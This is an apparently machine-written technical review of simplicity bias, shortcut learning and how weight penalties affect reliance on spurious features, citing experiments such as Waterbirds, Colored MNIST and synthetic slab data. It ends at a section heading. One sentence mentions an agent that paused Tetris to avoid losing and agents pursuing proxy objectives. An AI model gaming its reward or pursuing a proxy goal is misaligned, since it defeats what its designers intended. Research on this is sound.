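# Simplicity bias, shortcut learning and the effect of stronger regularization

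## What simplicity bias, shortcuts and regularization are

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a collection of labelled examples. Many different functions of the input would match the same examples, but training tends toward simple ones. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, and have used it to explain both why large networks do well on new data that resemble the training data and why the same networks fail when conditions change. Regularization is any addition to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data as well or better. A common form pushes the weights toward zero. There are sensible arguments for expecting this to make the failures either more frequent or rarer.

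A network learning to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds can get most labels right from the background alone if most waterbirds in the training photographs appear on a lake or the ocean and most landbirds appear in a forest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds around this case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them and 95 percent of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

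A standard image network fitted all of those training images. Its test accuracy was 97.3 percent when averaged over the four combinations of bird and background in their training proportions, but 60.0 percent on the worst combination. A network that relied only on the bird should not lose that much accuracy when the background changes.

Here the bird is the core feature, the property of the input that determines the label and keeps doing so when conditions change. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, formalize the distinction by assuming that the label depends only on the core feature, so that once the core feature is known, the spurious feature adds no information about the label. The two features are correlated only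 because, for example, boats tend to appear against blue backgrounds. A change of distribution is any difference between training and use in how often such combinations occur. As long as the proportions stay the same, the shortcut does no visible harm, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in standard training stops a model from relying on spurious cues alone.

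Researchers had studied shortcut learning for years under names such as dataset bias and covariate shift before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) brought the cases together. Its examples include a network that failed to recognize cows on a beach and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital from details such as a metal token on the X-ray. The paper also describes a toy experiment with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them: shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and position. A small fully connected network learned position. A test set with the same arrangement could not have revealed this, because all three rules would classify it correctly.

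Geirhos and colleagues extended the idea to agents, systems that learn to act for a reward, and cited an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing. A related worry is that a trained agent might pursue a proxy objective, a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere, much as a photo's background may predict the bird in training but not elsewhere.

Colored MNIST is the other dataset that recurs in this literature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by labelling handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), flipping a quarter of the labels at random, and colouring each digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 80 percent of cases in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent at test. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4 percent on the training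 data and 17.1 percent at test, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0 percent at test.

The two datasets test slightly different things. In Waterbirds, the core feature is the better predictor, because the species determines the label and the background is wrong 5 percent of the time. In Colored MNIST, random label flips cap the digit's accuracy at 75 percent, so colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, and using it helps any method that only minimizes training error. Failure on Colored MNIST therefore does not prove simplicity bias. Later papers also change how the dataset is built. Bombari and Mondelli, for example, use only zeros and ones, in blue and red, with labels that match the digit exactly. Interpreting a result on "Colored MNIST" therefore requires knowing which version was used.

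### Training for the average and training for the worst group

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's output for an example moves away from its label. With n examples and weights θ, it looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

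An average can hide a great deal. The 56 waterbirds on land make up a little over 1 percent of the Waterbirds training set, and a network could get all of them wrong at almost no cost to the average. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average over all examples with the average loss of whichever labelled group is worst off:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

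where n_g is the number of examples in group g. In Waterbirds the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Someone has to supply the group of each training example, though not of the test examples. The matching yardstick is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is usually one where shortcut and label disagree. The figure of 60.0 percent above is a worst-group accuracy.

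If a network is large enough to fit every training example, its training loss is close to zero in every group, and the two objectives are nearly equal. The difference between them then lies in how well the network does on new members of the rare groups, which neither formula measures.

### Several things people mean by "simple"

Claiming that a network picks the simpler feature requires a measure of simplicity, and the literature has several. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the linear pieces in the decision boundary, the surface between the classes. A feature is simple if a boundary with few linear pieces reaches the best accuracy that the feature allows. In their illustration, a nearly linear rule based on colour separates white swans from most bears but misclassifies polar bears, while a rule based on shape needs a more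 complicated boundary and classifies almost all the animals correctly.

A second measure is the size of the weights, usually the sum of their squares. A third is description length, the number of bits needed to write down a model, or the data once the model is known. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the bits for the model to the bits for the labels given the model, which come to −log₂ p(y|x) for each example. A more complicated model lowers this total only if its better predictions save more bits on the labels than the model adds. A fourth measure is learning speed, by which the simple feature is the one that training picks up first.

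These measures often agree, so people tend to use them interchangeably, but they can also disagree. For example, a feature might take values along a line, with the two classes in a hundred alternating stripes of equal width. The boundary needs 99 pieces, so the feature is very complex by the first measure. Yet a one-line program can compute the class by dividing the feature's value by the stripe width and checking whether the whole part is odd or even. The feature is also complex when measured by learning speed, since gradient-based training is known to fail on periodic functions with many stripes, as Shah and colleagues note when they introduce their own, much milder striped data.

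The size of the weights depends on the scale of the inputs, which has no effect on the number of pieces. Suppose colour reaches the network as +1 or −1 and shape as +0.1 or −0.1, and each predicts the label perfectly. To produce an output of ±1, colour needs a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 10, so their squared weights are 1 and 100. If the shape input is multiplied by 100, its weight falls to 0.1 and its squared weight to 0.01. Shape now needs a smaller weight than colour, though each boundary is still a single threshold. Bombari and Mondelli treat simplicity similarly in linear regression, tying it to how much the spurious feature varies along the direction in which it varies most.

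Description length is also ambiguous, because the number of bits depends on the code. A neural network's weights must be rounded to some precision before they are written down, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision changes the balance between the bits that describe the model and those that describe the data. How quickly a network learns a rule depends on its architecture. Position was the easy rule for the fully connected network in the stars-and-moons experiment, but Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. They add that what is easy to learn also depends on the training data, the loss and the optimizer. Calling a feature "simpler" without naming a measure therefore explains little, and may mean only that the network used it.

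### A bias in training and a pressure from the designer

For Shah and colleagues, simplicity bias is a leaning toward simple models that comes from the usual training methods themselves, among them stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. The bias is present even when the designer does nothing to encourage simplicity. Simplicity pressure is an explicit, adjustable addition by the designer, such as a penalty on the weights, a penalty on each bit of description, or pruning, which deletes weights or whole units. Regularization is a broader term that also covers additions with no particular tie to simplicity, such as penalties that use extra information about the data to steer a network away from a known shortcut.

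The pressure that researchers have studied most is the L2 penalty. In Bombari and Mondelli's notation the network now minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(\theta,z_i),g_i\big)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where z_i is an input, g_i its label, f(θ, z_i) the network's output, and ‖θ‖² the sum of the squared weights. The number λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 only the fit to the data counts, and as λ grows the optimum accepts a worse fit in return for smaller weights. In linear regression with a squared loss the method goes by the name of ridge.

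In deep learning, an L2 penalty is usually called weight decay, because under plain SGD it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) that an L2 penalty and true weight decay differ under adaptive optimizers such as Adam. These optimizers rescale each weight's gradient by the size of its past gradients, so an L2 penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than true weight decay would.

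Experiments do not always separate simplicity bias from the effect of regularization. The network that scored 60.0 percent on the worst Waterbirds group was trained with an L2 penalty at the usual λ of 0.0001, and it still fitted every training image. Its score therefore shows what happens with very light regularization rather than with no regularization.

Evidence for simplicity bias doesn't establish what stronger regularization would do, because the bias and the regularization may favour different solutions. Shah and colleagues observe that networks rely on one simple feature even when using several would give a larger margin. In linear models, favouring a large margin and favouring small weights lead to the same maximum-margin solution. On such data, encouraging small weights could in principle counteract the tendency to rely on one feature.

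### Why more pressure could help or hurt

Suppose that a network can either rely on the core feature or rely on the shortcut and get the exceptions wrong. Write L_core and L_short for the average losses of these solutions, and W_core and W_short for their squared weights. The core solution fits better and, let us assume, needs larger weights. The shortcut then has the lower penalized loss whenever

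$$\lambda > \frac{L_{\mathrm{short}}-L_{\mathrm{core}}}{W_{\mathrm{core}}-W_{\mathrm{short}}}.$$

The numerator is an average over all examples, and the two solutions differ mainly on the exceptions, so it is small when exceptions are rare. In Waterbirds, exceptions make up 5 percent of the images, or about 240. If λ is large enough, the added penalty for using the complex core feature exceeds the reduction in loss. By this argument, regularization makes shortcut learning worse.

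But the network in the opening case got all the exceptions right in training and still did badly on new images of the same kind, which suggests that it used the background for most of the data and memorized the exceptions one by one. Memorizing some 240 photographs takes capacity. If it takes more than learning a rule about birds would, a penalty ought to favor the core feature over the combination of shortcut and memorized exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives this argument some support. It reports that enlarging a model well past the point where it fits all its training data can raise the error on minority groups even as the average error falls, and it traces the effect in a linear setting to a bias toward memorizing as few examples as possible. If the shortcut depends on spare capacity,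 reducing that capacity might remove it.

A strongly regularized network can also reduce memorization by keeping the shortcut and no longer fitting the exceptions. Under ordinary training this raises the loss only slightly, because a few hundred errors barely move the average. Under group DRO it raises the loss much more, because a group that the network gets wrong becomes the whole objective. The same λ could therefore do harm under ordinary training and good under group DRO. Under ordinary training alone, the effect could even reverse as λ grows, with a moderate penalty discouraging memorization and a heavy one also suppressing the core feature.

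A shortcut can be more complex than the core feature, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is simpler. Marty and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST in which each image also has a small watermark, drawn from a bank of random patterns that differs between the sources of the data. The watermark helps to predict the label, but a network has to memorize an arbitrary number of patterns to use it, so it needs a longer description than the shape of the digit does. They call simplicity bias "a double-edged sword" for this reason. Pressure toward simplicity should favour the core feature over a shortcut of this kind.

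## Controlled experiments that offer a network a simple and a complex feature

Photographs are poorly suited to testing whether networks pick the simpler feature, because nobody can say how much simpler a lake is than the bird in front of it. Several research groups have therefore built datasets in which they know every feature that predicts the label, control how complex each one is, and can scramble one without changing the others.

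### One straight cut against several

Shah and colleagues build their data from single coordinates that they call blocks. In a linear block, the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and the negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold at zero separates the classes. In a k-slab block, the classes alternate along the line in k separate regions, and the boundary needs k − 1 pieces, so a 5-slab needs four and a 7-slab needs six. By this count, a linear block is simpler than a 5-slab, which is simpler than a 7-slab. Each block predicts the label perfectly by itself.

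The LMS-5 dataset combines one linear block with 49 5-slabs. In MS-(5,7), the simple feature is a 5-slab and the other 49 blocks are 7-slabs, so a preference for the simple feature cannot be explained by a preference for straight lines. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so no single input to the network corresponds to a single block.

The experiments test which blocks a trained network uses by shuffling a block's values across the test examples. The shuffled block keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries any information about the label. The AUC then measures how well the network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling a block that the network ignores leaves the AUC unchanged, while shuffling the only block it uses lowers the AUC to 0.5.

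The networks relied almost entirely on the simple block. In fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, shuffling the simple block brought the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while shuffling all 49 complex blocks together left it at 1.00. The AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so a network that relied slightly on the slabs might still have scored 1.00, but shuffling the complex blocks hardly changed the outputs themselves either. A network with 2,000 hidden units behaved the same way when it had 249 complex features and one simple one. Yet when Shah and colleagues removed the simple block, networks with the same number of training examples reached 100 percent accuracy from the slabs alone.

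Changing the training setup made no difference. The AUC after shuffling the simple block stayed between 0.495 and 0.502 across four activation functions and three optimizers. Scaling the initial random weights to a tenth or ten times their usual size had no effect, and neither did reducing the data to one linear block and one 7-slab block. Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer.

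An image version of the test stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class showed a zero above a car, and the other showed a one above a truck. Shuffling the digits reduced the AUC of four standard image networks to between 0.50 and 0.53, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the photographs. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

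### When the simple feature is the worse predictor

If every feature predicts the label perfectly, a network can ignore 49 of them without losing accuracy on data like the training set. Shah and colleagues therefore also made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. They moved 10 percent of the examples in the linear block into the band between −0.1 and 0.1, where position is unrelated to the label. The best linear rule is right on half of those examples, so its overall accuracy is 95 percent. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs that still predicted the label perfectly.

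For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The selected networks scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent on the training data but only 94.0 to 94.9 percent on the test data. Shuffling the noisy linear block reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had evidently used this weaker feature for most of the data and memorized the examples on which it failed, although any one of the slabs was enough for perfect accuracy. Combining several networks did not help. In a noisier version, where the linear rule could reach only 75 percent, groups of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75 percent because their members misclassified the same examples.

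This outcome is hard to explain as a preference for the shortest description. The training set had 40,000 examples, so the linear rule left about 4,000 labels undetermined, which take about 4,000 bits to record. A 7-slab rule needs a few extra thresholds and somewhat more precise weights, which should take far fewer bits. Unlike the networks, an ideal compressor of the kind that Marty and colleagues describe would have switched to the slabs.

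Shah and colleagues searched weight decay values only up to 0.0005. They report that larger values left both training and test accuracy at 95 percent even after 10 million updates, because the penalty kept the networks from fitting the noise. The linear rule alone achieves exactly 95 percent, so the heavier penalty appears to have stopped the networks from memorizing the exceptions while leaving them reliant on the linear shortcut rather than the slabs. However, this result appears only as a remark about the experimental setup, without shuffled accuracies to confirm which feature those networks used.

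### A regularization test with no room to get worse

Shah and colleagues also tested regularization. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units on data with one clean linear block and a set of 7-slabs. They combined two strengths of L2 penalty with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, at rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10. In all twelve combinations of depth, penalty and dropout rate, the AUC was 1.00 on intact data, 0.50 after they shuffled the linear block, and 1.00 after they shuffled the slabs.

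They concluded that neither dropout nor an L2 penalty had any effect on the bias. The stronger of the two L2 penalties was λ = 0.01, which is 20,000 times their default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for synthetic data. The strength of the weaker one is uncertain, because the appendix text gives 0.001 and the table gives 0.0001. This discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, since the two penalties gave the same results.

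The test shows that these penalties did not reduce the networks' reliance on the simple feature, but it could not have shown whether they increased it. Even with almost no penalty, the networks relied completely on the linear block, so the AUC was at chance after shuffling that block and perfect after shuffling the slabs. If the penalty had strengthened the networks' preference for the simple feature, every number in the table would have been the same. To detect such an effect, a test must start with a network that uses both features, so that its use of the complex one can fall as λ rises.

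The clean linear block also had no exceptions for the networks to memorize, so a penalty could not have helped by discouraging memorization.

### An order of preference among equally valid cues

Other designs leave more room for partial reliance on a feature. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each had three values and predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination of values and checked which cue the answers followed. A network that uses colour alone should score 100 percent when the labels follow colour and 33.3 percent, or chance, when they follow another cue.

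Scimeca and colleagues compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns to combine information across them. Over ten runs each, all three followed colour almost perfectly. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance on the other cues, but ResNet20 also picked up scale, shape and orientation to some degree, in that order. When they removed colour as a cue, scale took its place. The transformer trained with a weight decay of 0.0001. The other two used the Adam optimizer's default settings, which include no weight decay, so the preference for colour did not depend on weight decay.

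On photographs of faces where ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' answers. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had also found an unlabelled cue, a common risk with natural images even when the experimenter has balanced the known cues.

To estimate how complex each cue was, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could fit the labels with less than 1 percent training error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest version, with 273,000 parameters, could not fit orientation. ResNet20 used the cues in the same order. This agreement is partly expected, because a cue that a small ResNet20 fits easily is likely to be easy for a full-sized one to learn. But the other two architectures, which were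 not used in the estimate, also followed colour.

Scimeca and colleagues then asked how much of the space of possible weights corresponds to using each cue. They trained a ResNet20 to use one cue by giving it images in which only that cue predicted the label. They moved its weights a random distance, retrained it on the data where all cues agreed, and recorded how far they could move the weights before it switched to another cue. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large displacements. Networks that used shape, scale or orientation drifted toward colour, and those that used orientation did so after the smallest displacement. Networks that used shape withstood larger displacements than those that used scale, although ResNet20 had used scale more than shape, so the order of the displacements only loosely matches the order of the network's preferences.

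They also traced paths of near-zero training loss between networks that used different cues. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks kept following colour until close to the orientation end. Both measurements suggest that weights implementing a simple cue are more abundant, but they cover only the regions around solutions that training had found, not the total volume that each cue occupies.

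### Starting from weights that use the complex feature

If training tends to end up at the simple feature because most starting points lead there, a different starting point might protect the complex one. Shah and colleagues tested this with a network that they had first trained on 7-slabs alone, so that it classified perfectly without a linear feature. They mixed its weights with random ones,

$$M_\alpha=\alpha M_{\mathrm{slab}}+(1-\alpha)M_{\mathrm{rand}},$$

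and continued training on data in which a linear block had replaced a slab that the network did not use. With α below one half, the network ended up relying on the linear block alone. With larger α it kept some reliance on the slabs, though considerably less than it had started with. Even at α = 1, where training began from an undiluted slab network, it came to use the linear block as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that the starting network still had a small training loss, which gave gradient descent a reason to change it.

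The protection is therefore partial, and it requires knowing the complex feature in advance and having data that isolate it. A network in this state would be a better subject for the regularization test than the ones Shah and colleagues used, because it relies on both features and a penalty could shift its reliance toward either one.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that the order of learning has a related effect on a network's internal activity. They trained a network to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs, so that it had to learn both. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last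 hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap vanished only when they also counted every pattern of the four inputs as part of the hard feature, since there are many ways to build a complicated rule from its pieces. They found similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, but some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed them.

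These networks computed both features correctly, so a weaker representation of one feature in the hidden layer does not mean that the network neglects it. The experiment suggests that some of the advantage of simple features comes from being learned first and would shrink if training presented the features in another order.

### How easily a network can extract a feature, and how well it predicts

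In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) first looked for the preference in untrained networks. They passed images that varied in shape, texture and colour through networks with random weights, then fitted a linear classifier to the activity in the upper layers. Colour was the easiest property to recover, followed by shape and then texture. After they trained networks on labels that two of these properties predicted equally well, colour was still easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture. Training sometimes made the less recoverable property even harder to recover, although it predicted every label.

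This preference had limits. When one property predicted the label perfectly and another was only correlated with it, training strengthened the perfect predictor and left the other unchanged or weaker. The exception was at the highest correlation tested, 0.9, where the less reliable property also became slightly stronger.

A second experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more predictive hard one. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried the easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried the hard one, which required combining bits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the easy one from 50 to 100 percent. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80 percent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one.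 The hard feature could be recovered from the last hidden layer only in networks that used it.

The training set in that experiment had 256 examples, which is very few for learning a nonlinear rule. Marty and colleagues predict that learners move from simple features to complex ones as the training data grows, so a larger training set could shift the point at which the network switches between the two features.

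Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two influences more cleanly. They use predictivity for how often a feature indicates the correct label, and availability for how easily a network can extract it. Each example begins with two hidden numbers, a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c, whose signs usually match the label. The network receives 100 inputs that mix the two,

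$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length one. The factors α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input, so raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

On a grid of 900 test points, they also compared how closely a network's decisions followed the sign of the shortcut and the sign of the core feature. They then subtracted the same score for the statistically optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent because the two features are correlated. The result, which they call shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the data justify.

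When both features were 90 percent predictive, networks relied more heavily on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was 85 percent predictive and 64 times as strong in the input, they still relied on it too much, and this bias grew with the number of layers. Networks with one nonlinear hidden layer showed the bias, while linear networks showed little of it. The bias also appeared in images when Hermann and colleagues drew the two features as a circle and a square whose colours carried the information. An image network relied more on the larger object, even when it was less predictive.

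A penalty on squared weights should reinforce this bias, because a feature that is stronger in the input needs a smaller weight. Hermann and colleagues varied depth, width and activation function in these experiments but not the penalty, so their results do not show how large this effect would be. Their graded score would be well suited to measuring it.

### Planted features and natural ones

All of these experiments depend on features that researchers planted. The shuffling test works because each block can be changed without changing the others. But replacing the background of a photograph also changes the light around the bird and the contrast at its edges. A network may also use cues that nobody has a name for, as the example with faces suggests.

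The complex features are also unusually hard to learn gradually. Each class in a slab block is symmetric about zero, so the block has no linear correlation with the label, and the same is true of a rule that depends on whether a sum is odd or even. A rough first approximation to such a feature helps a network little, whereas even a crude outline of a bird's shape is useful. Networks trained on the digit-and-photograph images, which are more natural in this respect, still relied completely on the digit, but the two features sat in separate halves of the picture.

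When every feature predicts the label perfectly, the experimenter also chooses which one to call a shortcut. In the training data of Scimeca and colleagues, for example, shape and colour predict the label equally well. Such experiments show which rule a network adopts when several fit the training data equally well. Only the experiments with unequal predictors show a network adopting a rule that fits its own training data less well than another.

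The order of preference also does not carry over reliably from one dataset to another, because how easily a network learns a feature depends on how the images render it. The networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained favoured shape over texture, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are known for favouring texture.

Hermann and colleagues came closest to connecting the synthetic experiments to natural data by manipulating natural images. They built training sets from Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99 percent of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on images where it disagreed with the bird, far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. They then varied the background's availability, or how easily a network can extract it, while holding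 its predictivity fixed. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all made networks rely more on the bird. These results are good evidence that ease of extraction matters outside synthetic data.

Availability is harder to measure in a dataset that the experimenter did not build. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates it from a model and finds that the estimate rises with the correlation between shortcut and label. The estimate therefore mixes availability with correlation, which an experimenter can set separately when building a dataset. On Waterbirds, the estimate also missed a shortcut that the model learned later than another one.

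### Transformers and language models

Recent work extends the question to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the closest in design, trains transformers and fully connected networks on data with several features of chosen predictivity and availability. The features are noisy parities, rules that depend on whether the number of ones among k chosen bits is odd or even. The paper reports difficulty learning complex but highly predictive features even with large amounts of data and long training, consistent with the earlier results on smaller networks.

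*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies a related failure without adding a competing feature. Transformers trained on inputs with random errors recovered certain rules, such as parity and majority vote, better than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input in sequence. Those rules give the best predictions on both noisy and clean inputs. For other rules, the best predictor on noisy inputs differs from the true rule, and a transformer's preference for simple functions can then keep it from learning the true rule.

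Model size may strengthen the preference for simplicity. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gave forecasting models the beginning of a series and two possible continuations, one simpler than the other. The larger model assigned the higher probability to the simpler continuation more often than smaller models did. This test measures the probabilities that trained models assign to continuations, not which of two features they learned to use. In this setting, the preference made forecasts more robust.

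The evidence for language models is less direct. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a model can often predict the next word from a memorized phrase, a sentence template or the general topic, and argues that the loss can fall as soon as the model learns one of these cues, before it learns deeper features. The paper proposes briefly training a small model, using its loss on each example to separate easy examples from difficult ones, and showing the main model more of the difficult ones. But the loss would also be low if the model had learned the deeper feature. Distinguishing these cases would require text in which the easy cue and the deeper feature conflict, as colour and shape do in the test images of Scimeca and colleagues.

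## Why gradient training picks up the simpler feature

Networks tend to learn simple features even with little or no explicit regularization, so much of the cause must lie in how training changes the weights. At each step, training computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that receives almost no gradient stays near its random starting value. Theorists have found several reasons why the weights on a complex feature receive little gradient when a simpler feature is present. Their results differ on whether the network learns the complex feature later or never learns it.

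### Pushes that cancel

Shah and colleagues accompanied their experiments with a proof for a simplified version of their slab data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first input equals the label. The second input is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, at random, for positive ones, so it forms a 3-slab. The other d − 2 inputs are noise. Either of the first two inputs alone predicts the label perfectly.

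The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit fires and outputs the sum; otherwise it outputs zero. The output weights stay fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the input weights, which start small and random. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where f(x) is the network's output. The product y f(x) is the example's margin, which is positive when the network is right. The hinge loss falls steadily as the margin rises to 1 and is zero from there on.

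With enough data, Shah and colleagues prove that after a number of steps that does not grow with d, every hidden unit very probably has weights of about

$$|w_{\text{linear}}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}},\qquad |w_{\text{slab}}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The weight on the linear input is larger than the slab weight by a factor of at least order √d, and the slab weight has barely moved from its starting value. Even so, the network's test error is close to zero.

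The slab weight receives so little gradient because the examples push it in opposite directions. While the hinge loss is above zero, each example on which a unit fires pushes an input weight in proportion to y times the input. For the linear input this product is always 1, so all the pushes agree. For the slab it is +1 for half of the positive examples, −1 for the other half, and 0 for the negative ones. If the unit fires equally often on both halves, the pushes cancel. Apart from sampling noise, the gradients for a unit with output weight v are

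$$g_{\text{linear}}\approx-\frac{v}{2},\qquad g_{\text{slab}}=-\frac{v}{4}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1+w_2}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{s}\right)\right],$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the linear and slab inputs, s is the length of the vector of noise weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 inputs, a typical starting value of w₂/s is 0.01, which makes the bracket about 0.008. The slab gradient is then about 0.002v, or 250 times smaller than the linear one. As w₁ grows, the unit comes to fire on nearly all positive examples or nearly none, and the bracket shrinks further.

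Meanwhile, each step raises every margin by about η/4, where η is the step size. After about 4/η steps the margins reach 1, and the hinge loss and its gradient become zero. The proof covers the steps until just before that point, during which its upper bound on the slab weight grows by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

The cancellation depends on the slab's symmetry about zero. A complex feature with even a slight linear correlation with the label would receive a consistent gradient from the first step, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

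### Gradient starvation

A complex feature can also lose its gradient without any cancellation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where all examples of a class contain one feature and only some contain a second. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because it already uses the common one to classify the examples that contain both. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features of different strengths and proposed it as a leading cause of shortcut learning.

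The effect follows from the shape of the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. An example's push on every weight in the network is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The logistic loss scales each example's gradient by a factor that is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. This factor depends only on the margin, regardless of which feature produced it. Once the easy feature has raised an example's margin to 5, the example's gradient on the complex feature's weights is about 1/75 of what it was at the start. Unlike the gradient of the hinge loss, it never reaches zero, so some learning can continue.

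Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, and once it does, almost no gradient is left for learning chess from the positions.

The chess book has no positions with a wrong arrow, and such exceptions would change the result considerably. If a shortcut is wrong on 5 percent of the examples, as in Waterbirds, it might give margins of −5 on those and 5 on the rest. The factor at a margin of −5 is 0.993, so the exceptions contribute 0.05 × 0.993, about 0.050, to the average factor, while the other examples together contribute about 0.006. The exceptions therefore supply most of the remaining gradient, which could train the network to use the core feature. If the network memorizes the exceptions instead, their margins rise and this gradient disappears too.

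Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary. As in Shah and colleagues' regularization test, the network already relied on one feature, so the experiment could show only that weight decay did not reduce that reliance.

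Their theorem concerns a very wide network whose weights move so little during training that its output is nearly a linear function of them. Theorists call this the lazy regime. The loss includes an L2 penalty of fixed strength λ. If two features occur partly in the same examples and the first is stronger, then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the second. Strengthening the first feature therefore weakens the final response to the second. If each feature had its own examples, there would be no such effect, because a large margin on one example does not reduce the gradient from another.

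This theorem describes the endpoint of penalized training, whereas the usual explanation of starvation is about which feature the network learns first. It predicts a weaker, but not necessarily zero, response to the second feature. It also holds λ fixed, so it does not show whether a stronger penalty would worsen starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes the network's outputs instead of its weights.

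### A shortcut that competes with XOR

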